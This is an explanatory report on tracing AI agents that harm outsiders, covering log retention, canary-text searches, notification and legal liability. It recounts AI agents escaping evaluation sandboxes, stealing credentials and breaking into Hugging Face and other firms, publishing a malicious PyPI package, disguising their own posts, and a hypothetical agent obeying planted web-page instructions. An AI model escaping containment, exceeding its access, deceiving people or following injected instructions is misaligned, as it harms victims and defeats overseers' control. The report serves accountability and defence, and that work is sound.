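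Logs contain trade secrets, personal messages and other people's data, and keeping them longer means more data can be stolen. Some business customers have contracts under which the model host keeps no prompts or outputs. The host may still know which account called the model and when, but it can't search the text for a victim's name.

A sensible compromise is for the operator to delete prompts and results early, unless someone reports an incident, and keep a small index for longer. The index would hold times, destinations, accounts, session numbers and hashes of credentials, which is enough for the tile importer's search. It would still need protection, because a list of destinations can reveal a company's suppliers and plans.

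Existing designs support parts of this arrangement. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and outputs separately, under their own access controls, with only a reference in the main log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content and can disclose one event at a time. Kodathala's system can erase someone's encrypted data without deleting the log entry, so the hash chain stays intact, but investigators lose the erased content.

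The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems, and those that deploy them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which older accounts date to August 2026:

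| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Six months would have been long enough to cover the Hugging Face case, but these rules won't apply to many agents. An agent that buys hinges, for example, wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A European standard on logging was still awaiting approval in September 2026, and an international one was at the final-draft stage.

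### Who may search whose logs

Affected parties generally have no right to search an operator's or a model host's logs. They can ask the company to search them, but the company can refuse. Article 21 of the AI Act will let authorities obtain logs from providers of high-risk systems on a reasoned request, but it doesn't give affected parties the same power. Police can use their own legal powers, usually within one country. Affected parties can also go to court. English courts, for example, can order an innocent company that got mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Going to court costs money, and the logs may expire before the court decides.

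There are good reasons not to let victims search for themselves. The tile importer would see the activity of hundreds of companies that had done nothing wrong, and a competitor could pretend to be a victim in order to learn what another company's agents were doing. The holder of the logs should therefore run the search, as the software company did for the importer. A workable process would have four steps:

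1. The affected party proves that it controls the attacked system and sends a narrow request, with a time range, a destination and hashes of any credentials.
2. The log holder immediately preserves the matching records, before deciding whether to disclose anything.
3. It searches, reports whether it found a match, and stops any agent that is still causing harm.
4. It reveals the client's name only with the client's consent or under a valid legal order.

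The first three steps would have been enough to stop the hinge agent on Sunday night. The fourth protects clients from mistaken matches, but it may delay a victim who needs a name to claim compensation. An independent reviewer could check disputed searches, especially when the log holder is also the operator and has a reason not to find anything.

None of this helps a victim that doesn't know which company to ask. The tile importer found the software company through the source address, but it couldn't have found the model host that way.

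## Tracing an agent to an account by planting text

A victim with no clue to the account behind an agent can sometimes create a clue by sending the agent distinctive text. Suppose the hinge supplier puts an unusual reference code in a message to the furniture maker's agent. The harness will normally pass the message to the model, so the code will end up in the model host's log next to the account that made the call, and the host can search for it. Chocron and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol and call the planted text a canary.

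Security companies use the same word for a decoy that raises an alarm, such as a fake password or a folder of network diagrams that no employee needs to open. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), a post by Thinkst, which sells these decoys, argues that AI agents pursue their objectives so persistently that they fall for decoys at least as easily as people do. An alarm reveals that an intruder is present, but not who is responsible for it. A decoy that also contains searchable text can both reveal an agent and be used to trace it to an account, because the alarm records when the agent read the text.

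A canary goes into a model's input, and the host's records connect that input to an account. It also differs in this way from a watermark, which the host puts into the model's output.

### The four steps

The furniture maker's agent has asked the supplier's sales desk about bulk discounts, so the supplier can write back. With a national incident-response team as the authorized party, the protocol would work like this:

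1. The team drafts a reply from the sales desk that contains a made-up quotation number, Q-83KV-2206, and the supplier sends it.
2. The supplier's system records that the agent opened the reply at 23:14:05. The team allows two minutes on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks, then sends the number and the time window to every host that might be running the model.
3. Each host searches the text that went into its models during those four minutes. The team doesn't see any other customer's text.
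4. A host that finds the number identifies the session and the account. It can warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend the account itself, or give the team what it needs to start a legal process.

The supplier's price page would be a worse place for the number, because an agent that checks a price several hundred times a second is almost certainly using a script, which may never pass the page to the model.

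If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorized party has to guess where it will go next and plant the canary there. This is easy if the agent keeps returning to one page, and harder if it only tends to choose a certain kind of company. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.

The protocol depends on three assumptions. First, a host must run the model and still have the log, so the protocol doesn't work for customers whose contracts forbid keeping prompts. Second, the agent must read the canary at a known time. Third, the host must search honestly, keep the request secret from the operator, and refuse anyone without a legitimate reason to ask.

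### Exact strings and recognisable properties

The quotation number is a lexical canary, an exact string that the host can find with an ordinary text search. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking exercise when nobody filtered the agent's input. A long random string is also very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session.

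The string has to reach the model intact, however. A phone agent's speech recognition may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it. The paper plots results for eight visible canaries out of 30, and each of the eight still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the content of web pages first.

A semantic canary is a recognisable property of the content, such as a caller's mood or the type and layout of a web page. It can survive rewording, but the host needs a trained classifier to detect it. A single property, such as an angry caller, will also appear in many innocent sessions, so the authorized party secretly picks several properties at random from a longer list and plants them together. The host reports a match when it finds at least m of the k planted properties.

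Choosing m is a tradeoff between missing the right session and matching wrong ones. Suppose the classifier detects each planted property 95% of the time, and each property turns up in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. With five planted properties, the results would be:

| Properties required | Chance of finding the marked session | Wrong matches among 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
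| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 86 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.1 |

The properties of real pages aren't independent. A page with a product catalogue is likely to have many navigation menus too, so innocent pages match more often than this calculation suggests. The false-match rate therefore has to come from tests.

### What the tests measured

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings, with five planted properties in each:

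| Setting | Material | Unmarked items | Properties required | Marked items found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | Synthetic twelve-turn chats | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | An agent attempting 15 hacking exercises | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The conversation result is based on the most data, but a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote all the conversations, which cover everyday requests for help in 41 scenarios. A host's real traffic also includes code, legal documents and agents that run for hours, and nobody knows how often the planted combinations occur there by chance.

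The cyber result is much less certain. The agent ran on another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and the paper reports only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means 27 out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The false-match rate is also rough, because one session out of 150 changes it by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed, which tends to make results look better than they are.

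In the web and cyber settings, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any property, planted or not, so some of the success may come from length alone. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no length-matched controls. To check for this, they could have lengthened the unmarked pages in the same way, without planting the properties, and measured the false matches again.

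The web test also counts each page as one item, but a browsing agent may read dozens of pages in a session. The stricter rule of 5 out of 5 reduces false matches to 2.0% of pages and finds 86.3% of the marked ones. But if a host separately checked 20 unrelated pages from an innocent session, the chance of at least one false match would be about one in three. The host could avoid much of this risk by checking only the text that entered the model during the time window.

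Recovery falls against operators who resist, most of all in conversation, though resisting also makes their agents worse at their tasks.

### How many matches are wrong

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% can produce many wrong candidates, because it applies to every session in the window that did not read the canary. If 10,000 sessions were active and one of them had read it, the host would get about 150 wrong candidates and probably the right one. The table shows this for four of the tested settings.

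| Setting and rule | Chance of finding the right session | Wrong candidates | Chance that any one candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 150 | About 1 in 157 |
| Conversation, 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 20 | About 1 in 26 |
| Web, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 1,060 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Web, 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 23 | About 1 in 31 |

Even under the strict conversation rule, a host that suspended every matching account would cut off about 20 innocent customers and would miss the agent it was looking for about one time in five. If the victim doesn't know which host to ask and has to ask five, each with 10,000 sessions, the same rule would produce about 100 wrong candidates.

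A semantic match therefore justifies reviewing a session but not suspending an account. The host can check whether each candidate's transcript mentions the hinge supplier or contains a tool call to its website at the right time. An abuse team can manage 20 transcripts, although it means reading the work of 20 innocent customers. Preserving the candidates' logs in the meantime does the customers little harm.

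The authorized party could also plant a fresh set of properties later and look for accounts that match both times. If the false matches were independent, two searches under the looser conversation rule would leave about 2 wrong candidates instead of 150, and would still find the right account 93% of the time. In practice more than 2 would remain, because an account with long, varied sessions is likely to match repeatedly. The method works only if the agent stays active long enough to read both canaries.

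Even an exact match proves only that a session read the planted text. A search engine's crawler or a security researcher's agent could have read it, or the victim's staff could have pasted it into a chatbot to ask what it meant. The transcript can show whether the session went on to do the harm. Identifying the person behind the account takes separate evidence, because the account may have been stolen, as it probably was in the case of the 14 hacked companies.

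### Self-hosted models and attacks that have ended

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no outside host has a log to search. Their protocol still covers open-weight models that a specialist company hosts for others, but the authorized party then has to ask more hosts.

The victim often won't know which situation it is in. If every host asked reports no match, that doesn't rule anyone out. The operator may be running its own model, the agent may have used a host that nobody asked, or the canary may never have reached the model.

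After an attack has ended, it is too late to plant text, but a victim can look for distinctive text that its systems happened to send the agent, such as an error message with a unique request number. This text can serve as a lexical canary, which the paper defines to include any long enough piece of the agent's input that is unique within the time window. Ordinary web logs often record requests but not the server's responses, so a company that wants this option also has to keep some of its responses.

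Investigators have already used text that nobody planted to find an unknown account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. The administrator of several child abuse websites had told an undercover investigator about specific prompts he gave ChatGPT and the responses he got. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI for the matching account, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely because the responses were so long and specific. The case involved a person and a chatbot, but a host would need the same kind of search to find an agent's session.

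### The protocol and the July 2026 intrusion

Chocron and colleagues cite the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the problem they want to solve, but their protocol would have been hard to use during the intrusion. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder as fast as it could, and leaving the agents inside long enough to read a canary would have given them more time to steal data. Decoys prepared in advance would have avoided this conflict.

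Hugging Face also didn't know which host to ask, or whether there was one. The recovered actions that Schneier on Security quotes run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, almost 108 hours. A semantic search over that long a period would have produced too many wrong candidates to be useful. Searching for an exact string would still have worked, and Hugging Face had timestamps that could have narrowed the search.

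The credentials that the agents had stolen were also very good strings for Hugging Face to search for. It had revoked them by 16 July, so it could have shown one to a model host with little risk. OpenAI reports that agents shared a stolen production credential on their message board, so it probably appeared in many of their transcripts. If Hugging Face had sent that credential to OpenAI when the two companies spoke on 17 July, a search could have connected the intrusion to OpenAI three days earlier.

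That search would have succeeded only if OpenAI had looked beyond its customers' logs. The protocol covers logs connected to customer accounts, but these agents were running in an internal evaluation. A developer that receives a search request should include its own test and training runs, because an escaped test agent has no customer account.

A match would have identified the organization but not the agents that broke in, because hundreds of agents used the message board without joining the attack, and any of them might have read the credential there. A search with no end date could also have pointed to Hugging Face's own account, because Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack logs with hosted models.

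### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues suggest that the authorized party could be a police force, a platform's abuse team, an infrastructure provider or another accountable organization acting for victims. They require the host to authenticate and record each request, but don't settle who should qualify.

The police have the clearest legal route, but current rules suit known suspects better than unknown agents. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, in effect since January, requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company's US business discloses what a user typed or received. The request must also "unambiguously identify" the account, which is what a canary search is meant to find out. OpenAI's response to the 2025 warrant suggests that a unique piece of text may be enough to meet this requirement, but a list of 20 possible accounts is not.

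The same policy promises to tell users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids telling them or an exception applies, such as when someone has taken over the account. This conflicts with the protocol's requirement to keep the search secret from the operator. This matters less for a faulty agent like the hinge buyer, whose operator would probably want to know.

Private victims have a narrower route. In its rules for civil cases, published in April, OpenAI (2026) asks for a court order or subpoena that identifies the account where applicable, for instance by email address. It warns that an IP address alone may not be enough and that it may reject overly broad requests. A supplier that has only a source IP address and a quotation number would have to persuade a California court, and then OpenAI, that the number is specific enough.

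There are good reasons not to make these searches easy. A canary search starts with a piece of text and looks for whoever read it, like what lawyers call a reverse warrant. Pfefferkorn gives the example of asking Google for everyone who searched for a street address. The list might include an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A government could misuse canaries by planting a phrase on a protest group's website and asking hosts whose agents had read it.

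US law on such searches is unsettled. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored Communications Act already requires police to get a warrant for prompts and responses. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data from a company to find out who was near a crime. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the court left open whether a warrant for such data can be valid, and its reasoning may extend to other searches of large databases for an unknown suspect.

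If hosts agree to every request, they could receive many more, as Google did with location warrants. Pfefferkorn reports that after Google began complying, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. If model hosts did the same with prompts, victims of harmful agents would lose their best evidence.

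Who authorizes a search could reasonably depend on the kind of canary. An incident-response team could have standing permission to request searches for exact strings, as long as it can show that harm has occurred and that it sent the text only to the agent responsible. Any semantic search should require a court's approval, because it exposes many innocent customers to review.

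## Which organization is responsible

In the hinge case, tracing ends when the software company's records lead to the furniture maker. The supplier then knows whose agent overloaded its ordering system, but not who should pay for the lost morning. Suppose the harness had no rule for when to stop checking a price. The furniture maker set the task, the software company left out the rule, the developer's model kept checking, and the supplier did not limit requests.

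People use "responsible" for at least four different things, and here each has a different answer.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer in the hinge case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whose act or omission made a difference? | All four organizations |
| Control | Who could have prevented or stopped the harm? | Mainly the software company |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court order to pay, or to stop? | Uncertain |
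| Duty to repair | Who ought to help put things right? | The furniture maker, the software company and, by searching its logs, the model host |

The duty to repair is easy to overlook because it often doesn't involve money. A victim may need to know what an agent copied and which passwords to replace, and an organization that did nothing wrong may be the only one with that information.

### Four arrangements

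In August 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared three incidents in which agents harmed outsiders during security tests. It warned that treating them as the same kind of failure would lead companies to fix the wrong thing. The table adds an invented case from ordinary business use, in which a travel agency's booking agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and cancels 200 reservations at a hotel.

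| Arrangement | Who could have prevented the harm | Who held the evidence | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests its own models | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI for the facts, but not for legal liability |
| Anthropic's models run in a faulty environment involving a contractor, Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed the incidents and notified the victims |
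| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a company's model with safeguards off | AISI | AISI, the model's developer and GitHub | AISI disclosed the incident and helped clean up |
| A travel agency's agent is hijacked | The person who planted the text, the agency, the software company and perhaps the developer | The model host, the agency and the web page's owner | Probably nobody at first |

OpenAI's case is the simplest because OpenAI filled nearly every role. A flaw in JFrog's software let the agents out of their sandbox, so JFrog contributed to the harm, but OpenAI made a package store part of the sandbox's defences. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack but disputes that it broke the law.

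Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete traces of the models' activity as redress, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The traces may help other victims more than the computing power would help Hugging Face.

It is harder to determine who had control in the Irregular case. Lowenstein Sandler describes a configuration error, compounded by a misunderstanding between the two companies, that left a sandbox connected to the internet. Either company could have checked the connection, and each can now say it thought the other had. The three affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. They could not have brought a claim if Anthropic, a possible defendant, had not told them.

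Anthropic at first described the cause as a failure of the environment, which puts less of the blame on its models. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* went further and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

AISI had the most control in its case because it had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. But it didn't have all the evidence, because the developer gave it only summaries of the model's reasoning, which AISI warns may be less faithful than the reasoning itself. The agent had also edited its own public posts to look harmless, which made GitHub's independent records more valuable.

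In the hijacking case, the person who planted the text is most to blame but is also the party least likely to be found. The hotel will probably complain to the travel agency, because the agent used the agency's login to cancel the bookings. The agency could have given its agent a login that couldn't cancel bookings, and the software company could have made the harness require a person's approval first. The transcript containing the planted text is the crucial record, because whoever controls the web page can delete the original.

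### Why nobody has charged OpenAI

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI over the July intrusion. The question is fair, since a person who broke into Hugging Face with stolen passwords would expect to face charges. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had still not filed criminal charges as of 13 October.

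The main obstacle is intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system can carry out the forbidden act but can't have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Companies can commit crimes too, but courts normally establish a company's intent by attributing an employee's intent to it. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

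Prosecutors can instead charge the person most directly involved. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The closest equivalents at OpenAI might be the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Charging them would be a poor result, because they didn't design the sandbox or decide to restart the tests on 7 July.

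An organization can sometimes be responsible for harm it knew about but did not order. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued OpenAI in September, alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech* (2011), willful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. A California court might apply a different test.

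LASST's best evidence is how soon OpenAI restarted the evaluations after the takeover of Artifactory, which looks reckless. It is weaker evidence of willful blindness, because OpenAI responded to the takeover before restarting them. A prosecutor would have to prove the mental state beyond reasonable doubt, but LASST only has to meet the lower standard of a civil case.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", Mills reports. Its effect would depend on the state of mind it required. If prosecutors still had to prove that the operator intended the break-in, a case like OpenAI's would remain difficult to prosecute. A law that punished every unauthorized access, however careful the operator, would also apply to a travel agency if a stranger hijacked its AI agent.

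### The two California lawsuits

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorized access, including access by OpenAI's agents, and isn't seeking damages.

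California's hacking law requires knowing access without permission. To stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST relies on AB 316, a state law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central rule that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 removes that defense, but LASST must still show that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires.

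LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own, even though the agents didn't hack it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public. A court may well ask whether an advocacy group can create its own injury by choosing to respond to an incident. Hugging Face wouldn't have this problem, but it hasn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes this to "structural reasons" that he doesn't specify. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

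California sued OpenAI on 16 November, making claims that depend less on what the company knew about any particular break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking an injunction, disgorgement (giving up gains from the alleged wrongdoing) and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

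The public nuisance claim is uncertain because such claims normally concern a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road, and California has to connect break-ins at particular organizations to a danger for everyone who uses the internet. The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the state can argue that the promise was misleading without proving that anyone foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence to a claim about OpenAI's own promises.

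California alleges that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own alert came a day earlier but concerned only its own network, so the company could have known that agents were misbehaving there without knowing about the attack. This distinction matters when judging OpenAI's monitoring.

The state is also disputing OpenAI's response to its subpoenas, which it says consisted mostly of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Both lawsuits are at an early stage, and neither is likely to result in a payment to Hugging Face. No settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face is publicly known.

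### Negligence and contract

A victim that wants compensation would more naturally sue for negligence. It would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Reasonable care is harder to judge when agents are unpredictable. Mukherjee and Chang warn that a user can say it gave a lawful, general instruction and a developer can say it built a general-purpose tool, so neither seems to have foreseen the harm.

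Foreseeability is less of a problem in the July case. A company that tests hacking with reduced safeguards can foresee hacking, even if it can't foresee the target. The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts in the US and England often refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The hinge supplier lost orders but no physical property, so it might recover nothing even if it proved that the software company was careless.

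Contract law avoids some of these problems, but the victim usually has no contract with the operator. The AISI case is a partial exception, because the agent used GitHub under GitHub's terms of service. Lowenstein Sandler says breach of such terms may be the most immediate legal claim, and notes that GitHub reportedly confirmed a violation. That claim would belong to GitHub, not to the software maintainers whom the agent deceived. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, but its agents used other people's credentials, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's customer terms covered what they did.

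Contracts between the developer, the evaluator and the operator can decide who bears the final cost of harm. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, could have agreed which of them would pay if a sandbox leaked, but such an agreement can't stop an outsider from suing either company.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. US courts have often declined to treat software as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed.

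The directive also deals with the problem that the defendant usually has the evidence. It works like this:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this.

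For an agent, the relevant evidence could include transcripts and test results. A company that deleted its logs might find it hard to rebut the presumption.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, which rules out most of the victims discussed here. Hugging Face, the hinge supplier and the hotel are all companies. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal data files, so someone may have a claim if an agent deletes their family photos, but it doesn't cover copying alone. An unreleased research model may also fall outside the rules, because its developer hasn't placed it on the market. Legislators could still borrow the disclosure rule for claims between organizations, where it would be at least as useful.

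### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework, Operational Agency, that uses an agent's behaviour as evidence of fault by the people behind it. They describe it as a "permeable legal fiction". The law treats a corporation as a person, which often prevents claims against the people behind it. Under Operational Agency, by contrast, a court would examine an agent as if it had intentions and foresight, but only to find the human choices that shaped its behaviour. The agent would never be a defendant. They reject making AI systems legal persons, partly because companies could avoid liability by using an agent without assets.

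The framework examines three characteristics:

| Characteristic | What it stands in for | What a court might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | What was the agent trying to achieve, and who gave it that goal? |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | What consequences could the agent predict, and who should have known? |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Which safeguards did it have, and who left others out? |

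Investigators then draw an Operational Agency Graph, a map of how people, organizations and AI systems affected one another. They add the three characteristics to the map and use it to trace fault to developers, deployers, users and companies that fine-tuned the model.

A graph of the hijacked booking agent might contain the links below. All the evidence is invented.

| Link | What the records show | What it suggests |
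|---|---|---|
| Unknown person → web page → agent | Hidden text tells agents to cancel bookings at the hotel | Intent to cause harm |
| Travel agency → agent | The task is to find cheaper rooms, but the login also allows cancellations | A lawful goal with too much permission |
| Software company → agent | The harness asks for approval before payments but not before cancellations | A missing safeguard |
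| Developer → agent | The model notes that guests will lose their rooms, then cancels anyway | Poor resistance to planted instructions |
| Agent → hotel | 200 cancellations in four minutes | The harm |

Goal-directedness distinguishes the agency's role from that of the person who planted the text. The agent was looking for cheaper rooms until it opened the page, and then it pursued that person's goal. The safety architecture mainly implicates the software company, which had already built an approval step and could have extended it with little effort. The agency is also at fault for the broad login, but to a lesser degree.

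The developer's share is harder to judge. The agent predicted the harm, but that doesn't mean the company foresaw it. The same difficulty would arise in the July case. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", which shows what the models could recognise but not what OpenAI's staff expected. The finding would be much stronger evidence against a developer if earlier tests had shown models recognising harm and continuing anyway.

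The graph helps stop investigators from blaming the first organization they find. It doesn't determine how much each link should count, and it is only as reliable as the records behind it. If the developer keeps the model's reasoning private or provides only a summary, investigators will have the least evidence about the link that is hardest to judge.

### Should the operator always pay?

A simple alternative is to make the operator liable whatever the cause. The operator chose to use the agent, benefits from it, and can buy insurance. It is also often the easiest organization for victims to find. The hotel could claim from the travel agency without learning how the model worked or who had hidden the text. The agency could then try to recover the money from others.

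However, the operator may have had little control. A three-person travel agency can't inspect a model or renegotiate a large AI company's terms. If the operator always bears the loss, the software company has less reason to add the missing approval step. The rule can also be hard to apply to tests, because two companies may disagree about which of them was operating the agent.

A cap on liability would answer part of this objection, and Mukherjee and Chang describe a precedent in Roman law. A master was fully liable for a slave's business dealings if he had ordered them. If the slave was managing a fund on the master's behalf, the master's liability could be limited to the value of the fund. By analogy, an operator could be fully liable for what it told an agent to do, and liable up to an insured limit for anything else.

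Sharing liability along the chain puts more of the cost on those who could have prevented the harm. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer, but agents now pass work to other companies' agents that no person selected. AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't specify how to divide damages among them. Srinivasan suggests three rules.

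Suppose the hotel loses €100,000 and nobody finds the person who planted the text. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the software company, 30% to the travel agency, which is bankrupt, and 20% to the developer.

| Rule | What the hotel can recover |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault: each company pays only its share | €70,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each company can owe the full amount | €100,000, from the software company or the developer |
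| Presumption that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible | Up to €100,000 from the software company, unless it shows that the main fault lay elsewhere |

Dividing responsibility among organizations is difficult because someone has to prove each one's share. Srinivasan acknowledges that most systems don't record what passes between agents, and wants regulators to require a log of every handoff and an identity for every agent. Until they do, a victim could spend more on working out the shares than it lost. An exercise that *Lowenstein Sandler* recommends to companies gives an idea of the work involved. The company chooses one important agent task and tries to reconstruct it from records alone, checking which records someone could have edited and which would still exist after 90 days.

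For ordinary commercial use, the operator should probably compensate the victim first, up to an insured limit, and then recover from the other companies according to their fault. A company that failed to produce its logs would face a presumption against it, as under the EU directive. In tests with reduced safeguards, the organization that removed the safeguards should pay the victim in full, even if a contractor built the sandbox, and settle the contractor's share afterwards. The rule is stricter here because that organization knows about the danger and the victim doesn't.

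## Telling the people and organizations affected

A company can't replace stolen passwords or claim compensation for a break-in it hasn't noticed. A notification from whoever ran the agent may be its first sign that anything happened. Publishing a report isn't enough alone, because developers usually leave out the victims' names, and a company that reads about attacks on three unnamed organizations can't tell whether it is one of them.

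### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the recipient find the agent's activity in its own logs and repair the damage. In the tile importer's case, an agent used a stock clerk's login to copy a price list, and the software company behind the harness found the session. It could now send the importer either of these notices:

| Part of the notice | Vague version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
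| What the agent touched | "Some of your data" | It logged in as a stock clerk and copied the price list. There is no sign so far that it changed anything |
| When | "Recently" | Sunday, 23:14:05 to 23:31:40 UTC |
| Which agent | "An automated system" | Instance 2071, in one session, with the name of the model |
| Indicators of compromise | None | Source addresses, a hash of the login, and the user-agent string |
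| What happened to the copy | Nothing stated | The company has isolated it and will delete it when the importer agrees |
| Whom to ask | A general support address | A named engineer and a case number |

The times and indicators are the most valuable part of the notice, because the importer can use them to check everything else. The session count also matters, because a company attacked in several sessions may clean up after only one if the notice leaves out the rest.

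An unexpected email saying that an AI agent has broken into your systems looks a lot like a scam. The sender should therefore include a case number that the recipient can confirm by calling a phone number on the sender's public website. The sender should also send the first notice before it finishes investigating, mark what it isn't sure about, and correct the notice later.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

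OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. All three involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on Monday 27 July and published on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organizations, which had noticed nothing, and was still trying to reach the third.

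In the first incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

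It is hard to know whom to notify about a malicious package. Anthropic gave PyPI's team the relevant indicators, but its July post doesn't mention the owners of the other 14 systems, whom Anthropic may not have been able to identify. Those owners could have checked their own machines if they had known the package's name, but the post leaves it out.

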